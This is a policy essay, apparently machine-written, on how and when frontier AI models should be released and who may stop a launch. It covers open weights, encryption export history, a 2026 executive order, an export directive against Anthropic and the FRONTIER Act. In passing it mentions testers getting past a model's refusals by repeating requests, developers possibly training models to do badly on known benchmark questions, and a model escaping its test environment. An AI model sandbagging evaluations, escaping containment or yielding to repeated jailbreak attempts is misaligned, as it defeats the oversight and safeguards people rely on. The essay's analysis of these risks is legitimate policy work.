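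Nobody knows what would have happened without the head start. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and he now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for a period of expensive, forced repairs.

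Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 did not cause the immediate disaster some people had predicted for a leaked Mythos. But by the time GLM-5.3's weights were released, people had been repairing software for five months. We would also expect a calm September if that delay had worked. The evidence suggests that the delay was useful but too short.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

A company that expects rivals to catch up may argue that releasing its own model poses little marginal risk, and this is sometimes correct. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, keeping the slightly stronger Mythos Preview from ordinary customers would have protected few people.

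The argument that rivals will release anyway fails when every developer relies on it. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models with unpublished weights. Each expects the other to publish, so each concludes that its own release will make no difference. Both publish, although the public would have been safer if both had waited.

Small steps cause a similar problem. If each new release raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, no company will think its own model matters much. After ten such releases, though, the chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start:

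1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

The fixed baselines in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks avoid this problem but have the opposite fault. A company that followed one strictly could hold back a model even when anyone can already download an equally capable one. A fairer test would compare a new model only with models already available in the same way, because publishing a model's weights can be harmful even if an equally capable closed model, with filters and account checks, already exists.

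Rivals do not always release models as soon as they can. In August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights and gave safety as the reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, said that to the best of their knowledge this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly delayed a release for safety reasons, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay lasted only weeks, but it counts against the assumption that Chinese companies will publish everything immediately, whatever American companies do.

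### Open weights and the tiered release proposal

Nobody can recall published weights, and the safeguards trained into open-weight models are often weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

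*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025; reposted February 2026) proposes a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Most models could stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, researchers would need approval to download it, as they do for the genetic and health records in UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. Government institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

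The proposal addresses an inconsistency. In 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people develop weapons, while DeepSeek published a model with few restrictions, even though it scored higher on general benchmarks. The proposal's weak point is the tier that lets approved users download a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. One leak is enough to make restricted weights public, so the sandbox is much safer for a dangerous model. Özcan and colleagues also want developers to build in safeguards that resist tampering, but they describe these methods as early-stage.

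In August 2026, three people familiar with the White House's plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models said it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Open models were less capable than the best American ones at the time, so reviewers with limited staff had some reason to start elsewhere. But the exemption depends on how a company releases a model, not on what the model can do, and within weeks Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 approached the abilities that had alarmed officials in April. A voluntary American review might not have reached Z.ai, but it could reach a company such as Amazon, which published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Reviewing open-weight models first would be more sensible, because reviewers can do nothing about a problem they find after release.

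### Why the United States relaxed its controls on encryption

The US government has tried before to keep powerful software from spreading abroad. For much of the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could generally export only software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. Netscape therefore made a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a weaker 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 computers to break a message encrypted by the 40-bit version in eight days.

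The export controls became harder to defend as foreign companies caught up. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American firms were losing sales to these products, and online shopping needed strong encryption everywhere. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, persuaded two courts that source code was a form of speech. In January 2000 the government let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single technical review.

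The controls, meant to weaken foreigners' security, also did lasting damage to Americans' security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using them.

The history of encryption controls applies only partly to frontier models. As with encryption, a limit on American models will achieve less as foreign developers publish comparable ones, and it will burden defenders for as long as it lasts. But encryption mostly protects people, whereas a model that finds flaws is equally useful for attack. Training a frontier model also takes huge numbers of advanced chips, while a few capable programmers could write strong encryption on ordinary computers. Export controls on nuclear equipment have lasted much longer than those on encryption because few factories can make the equipment and nobody can copy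 it over the internet. Frontier models are similarly hard to produce, but once their weights are public, people can copy them over the internet as they did encryption software.

### Limits on release and the concentration of power

Supporters of open models also object that holding them back leaves a few companies in control of a technology everyone needs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on phones with no signal. They did not need anyone's permission, and no company can change their models or take them away. Open models are often cheaper, too. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 to run with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it most resembled.

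These examples are good reasons not to restrict open models in general, but weaker reasons to publish the weights of the most dangerous ones, because a model small enough to run on a farmer's phone is far less capable than a frontier model. Limits that covered only a handful of models, for a few months each, would affect almost none of this work.

The concern about power is more serious for the frontier models themselves. While the public waits, the developer's own staff can keep using the model, including to build the next one. A long delay could widen the company's lead, and a company might exaggerate a danger to get that advantage. Publishing the weights would end the advantage, but it would also give the model to anyone who wanted to attack a hospital. A company could reduce the problem by announcing when a restriction will end, or which repairs and safeguards would end it, and by giving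 defenders outside the largest firms access in the meantime. Anthropic did not set an end date when it announced Mythos Preview.

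## Who should have the power to stop a launch

A company that holds back a dangerous model can also release it whenever it likes, so many people want someone outside the company to have the power to stop a launch. In June 2026 the US government used such a power against Anthropic. It most likely relied on a law that Congress wrote to control exports of dual-use goods and technology, and it did not publish its reasons.

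### What Executive Order 14409 asked for

President Trump had planned to sign an order on frontier models in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to attend. The White House then abruptly postponed the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical version, Executive Order 14409.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The order includes no similar test of biological risks.

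Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company that took part could ask whether a model under development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the first outside users, called "trusted partners". The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so a developer that gave officials the full 30 days and its partners another month would launch publicly about two months after handing the model over.

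The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court, and it leaves agencies free to use their existing powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, probably because a company that sells to the public rarely knows its customers' citizenship. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

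Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the directive's legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export controls usually work through published lists of goods and buyers. But the act also lets the Commerce Department send a company a private "is-informed" letter, saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China.

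The letter to Anthropic, if that is what it was, went much further. It covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, and applied to models that had not been under export controls before. Just Security calls this breadth unprecedented. The letter was also a sharp change of policy. In May 2025, the same department had announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's AI export rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

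Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. It said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time, so its side is harder to describe. Both could have been partly right, because a bypass that works on many models does little harm on a weak one but could be serious on a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

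An export control was a poor tool for that problem, though. If users could bypass the safeguards, an American criminal could have done as much damage as a foreign one, but the order barred only foreigners. It cut off American users too only because Anthropic could not easily tell them apart from foreign ones. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the same order and kept offering the model, with the same weakness, to most of its American customers.

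### GPT-5.6 and the green light

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. Instead, it released a limited preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Altman told users it was "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes all three statements.

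The following week, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

The official was right in the narrow sense that no law required OpenAI to ask. But it is hard to refuse a request from a government that has just taken a competitor's best models off the market. According to Altman, OpenAI would have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone 12 days earlier if officials had not intervened.

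### The framework that nobody published

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. Shortly before that, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they would really be voluntary. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe it. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

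The administration had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) or by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote at the time that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. That last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before launch.

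Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants it to publish the framework. A large company that has read the rules can plan its launches around them, while a smaller one has to guess. The reported exemption for open-weight models reduces this disadvantage, but a developer cannot safely rely on an exemption it has not seen.

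The government has good reasons to keep the hacking benchmark secret. A developer could train a model to do badly on known questions, and the questions might give attackers ideas. But the government could publish the deadlines, the grounds for a decision and the way to challenge one without revealing the questions.

No one has confirmed how the framework affected the autumn launches. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, on 3 September, which is the order the White House wanted. But OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution, because it had just rated Astra Critical for hacking. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying customers and developers at once, so if the government reviewed that model, the review must have come before then. The clearest sign that the government still has a role is Anthropic's October access rules, under which the company and the US government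 together review applicants for its most permissive tier.

### How the June order compares with a grounding

Aviation is a useful comparison because the FAA also has to act quickly at times. The table compares its airworthiness directives with the June order and the August framework.

| | FAA airworthiness directive | June order to Anthropic | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | An unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design | None | None; the benchmark is classified |
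| Technical grounds | The FAA publishes them with the directive | Not published | NSA's assessment, which it may share with developers |
| Notice | Usually a period for comments, which the FAA can skip in an emergency | Unconfirmed | Developers choose to take part before release |
| Appeal | A federal appeals court | Very limited, if the order relied on the 2018 act | Unconfirmed |
| Equal treatment | Every aircraft of the type | One company | Reported exemption for open-weight models |

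Acting without notice is the easiest part of the June order to defend. If officials believed people were about to use a bypass to attack hospitals, they could not reasonably have waited a month for public comments. But the FAA explains even its emergency directives, so airlines and engineers can check the reasoning and manufacturers know what they must repair. By contrast, other AI companies could not learn from Anthropic's case what the government considered dangerous.

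The lack of an appeal is a more serious weakness. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual rules under which American courts review what agencies do. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but arguing that the government got the facts wrong will usually be much harder. Anthropic's defence was a factual argument that the weaknesses were minor and common.

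It is difficult to judge whether the government treated Anthropic the same as other companies. In February the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were fighting over the label in court. Just Security notes that the dispute made some people suspect that the government was targeting the company. An innocent explanation is also possible, because Fable 5 was the first model of its class that anyone could buy, and a government worried about hacking had reason to start there. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later support this explanation, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order. If the government had published its reasons, outsiders could have compared the two cases.

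### The administration's case and the charge of licensing

The administration presents its role as help rather than regulation. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the order, lists the aims as stronger cyber defences, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation". It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic's first invitations largely left out organisations of these kinds.

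The order also created a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute repairs. It opened in mid-July, about two weeks late. Repairs had become the bottleneck by then, so the clearinghouse may protect more people than any review of a new model.

The administration could add that it had to use existing laws. Congress had given no agency the power to suspend a dangerous AI model, and officials may have secret information about attackers that no company has. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

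The think tank nevertheless calls the result licensing in all but name. It says none of the government's steps amounts to a licensing system alone, but together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It warns that officials could secretly give only one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model to benefit a competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened.

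The charge fairly describes how companies now have to behave, but the arrangement is in some ways worse for them than a real licence. An aircraft manufacturer whose design meets the published requirements is entitled to a type certificate. OpenAI had no conditions to meet that the public could see, and meeting any conditions would not have given it the right to launch. The arrangement does not protect the public well either, because a company willing to risk the government's anger could refuse to take part.

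Most of these critics do not want to leave the decision to companies. The Center for American Progress would consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that people should not have to rely on trust in institutions to accept AI's high-stakes outputs when verifiable evidence is possible. This argument applies equally to a company's claim that a model is safe and a government's claim that it is dangerous.

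### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most detailed attempt to put the power to stop a launch into law is a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill grew out of a broader one, the Great American AI Act.

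The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All of them would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The strictest duties would apply to companies with at least $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period.

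Each of the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike an auditor, which can pass a company for following a weak framework, it would have to say that the framework was inadequate.

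A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. Developers would choose their own verifiers, and because this could reward lenient ones, the bill requires Congress's auditors to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

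Developers that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. A company just above the $5 billion threshold has about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, so a violation that lasted a year could cost it $365 million, or 22% of that revenue. The same penalty would be a far smaller share of a much larger company's revenue.

Under the bill, a company could launch a model without anyone's approval. Only the Secretary, not the verifier, could suspend a model, after concluding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The order could also cover training and internal use, so the Secretary could act if a model was escaping its test environment.

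### June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

If the bill had been law when the government became worried about Fable 5, the Secretary could have issued a provisional order on 12 June. The Secretary would first have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would have had to state its preliminary basis and the conditions for lifting it. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June.

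Anthropic could have requested a hearing at any time up to 22 June. The Secretary would have had to show it the information behind the order, prove that there was enough evidence, and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would have expired by 27 July. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have needed a final order with published reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after finding again that the risk exists. Breaking any emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

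Under the bill, Anthropic would have been much better informed, but it probably would not have got its models back any sooner. Except for constitutional claims, a company can challenge only a final order in court, and the actual controls ended after 18 days. The hearing, run by the department that issued the order, might not have finished by then. The public might have seen no official explanation until the Secretary lifted the suspension. If the bill let a judge review provisional orders that last more than a week or two, the company could at least be heard in court earlier.

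The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent another private letter on those grounds. But an official could still restrict a model without the procedure by giving another reason, such as keeping American technology from a foreign rival. If Anthropic was right that the weaknesses were minor, the government would have had to give such a reason or leave the models unrestricted.

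The bill's computing threshold creates another gap. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. The bill would not let the Secretary suspend those models, nor would it protect them from an export order. The new Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. A definition based on tested abilities would suit an emergency power better, because officials would use the power only after they had evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

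The bill would close a gap that aviation left open. Unless an emergency order says otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs, so a company could not escape the order by making small changes and launching the model under a new version number.

### The other bills, and the next Congress

In early June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, with no end date. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California,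 New York and Illinois laws as the targets. In return, state attorneys general could enforce the act by suing developers.

| Bill | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The Secretary of Commerce, temporarily, in an emergency | In committee in September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers could not deploy a model without complying with an Energy Department testing programme | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
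| Sanders's superintelligence bill | A new federal department would enforce a permanent ban | Announced; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unconfirmed | Introduced by August 2026; not law |

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eight days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

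Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests this could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trahan's support gives the FRONTIER Act a sponsor in the new majority. But President Trump would have to sign a bill that limits his own power over AI models, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto. Until one of those happens, the government can use export law again, as it did in June.
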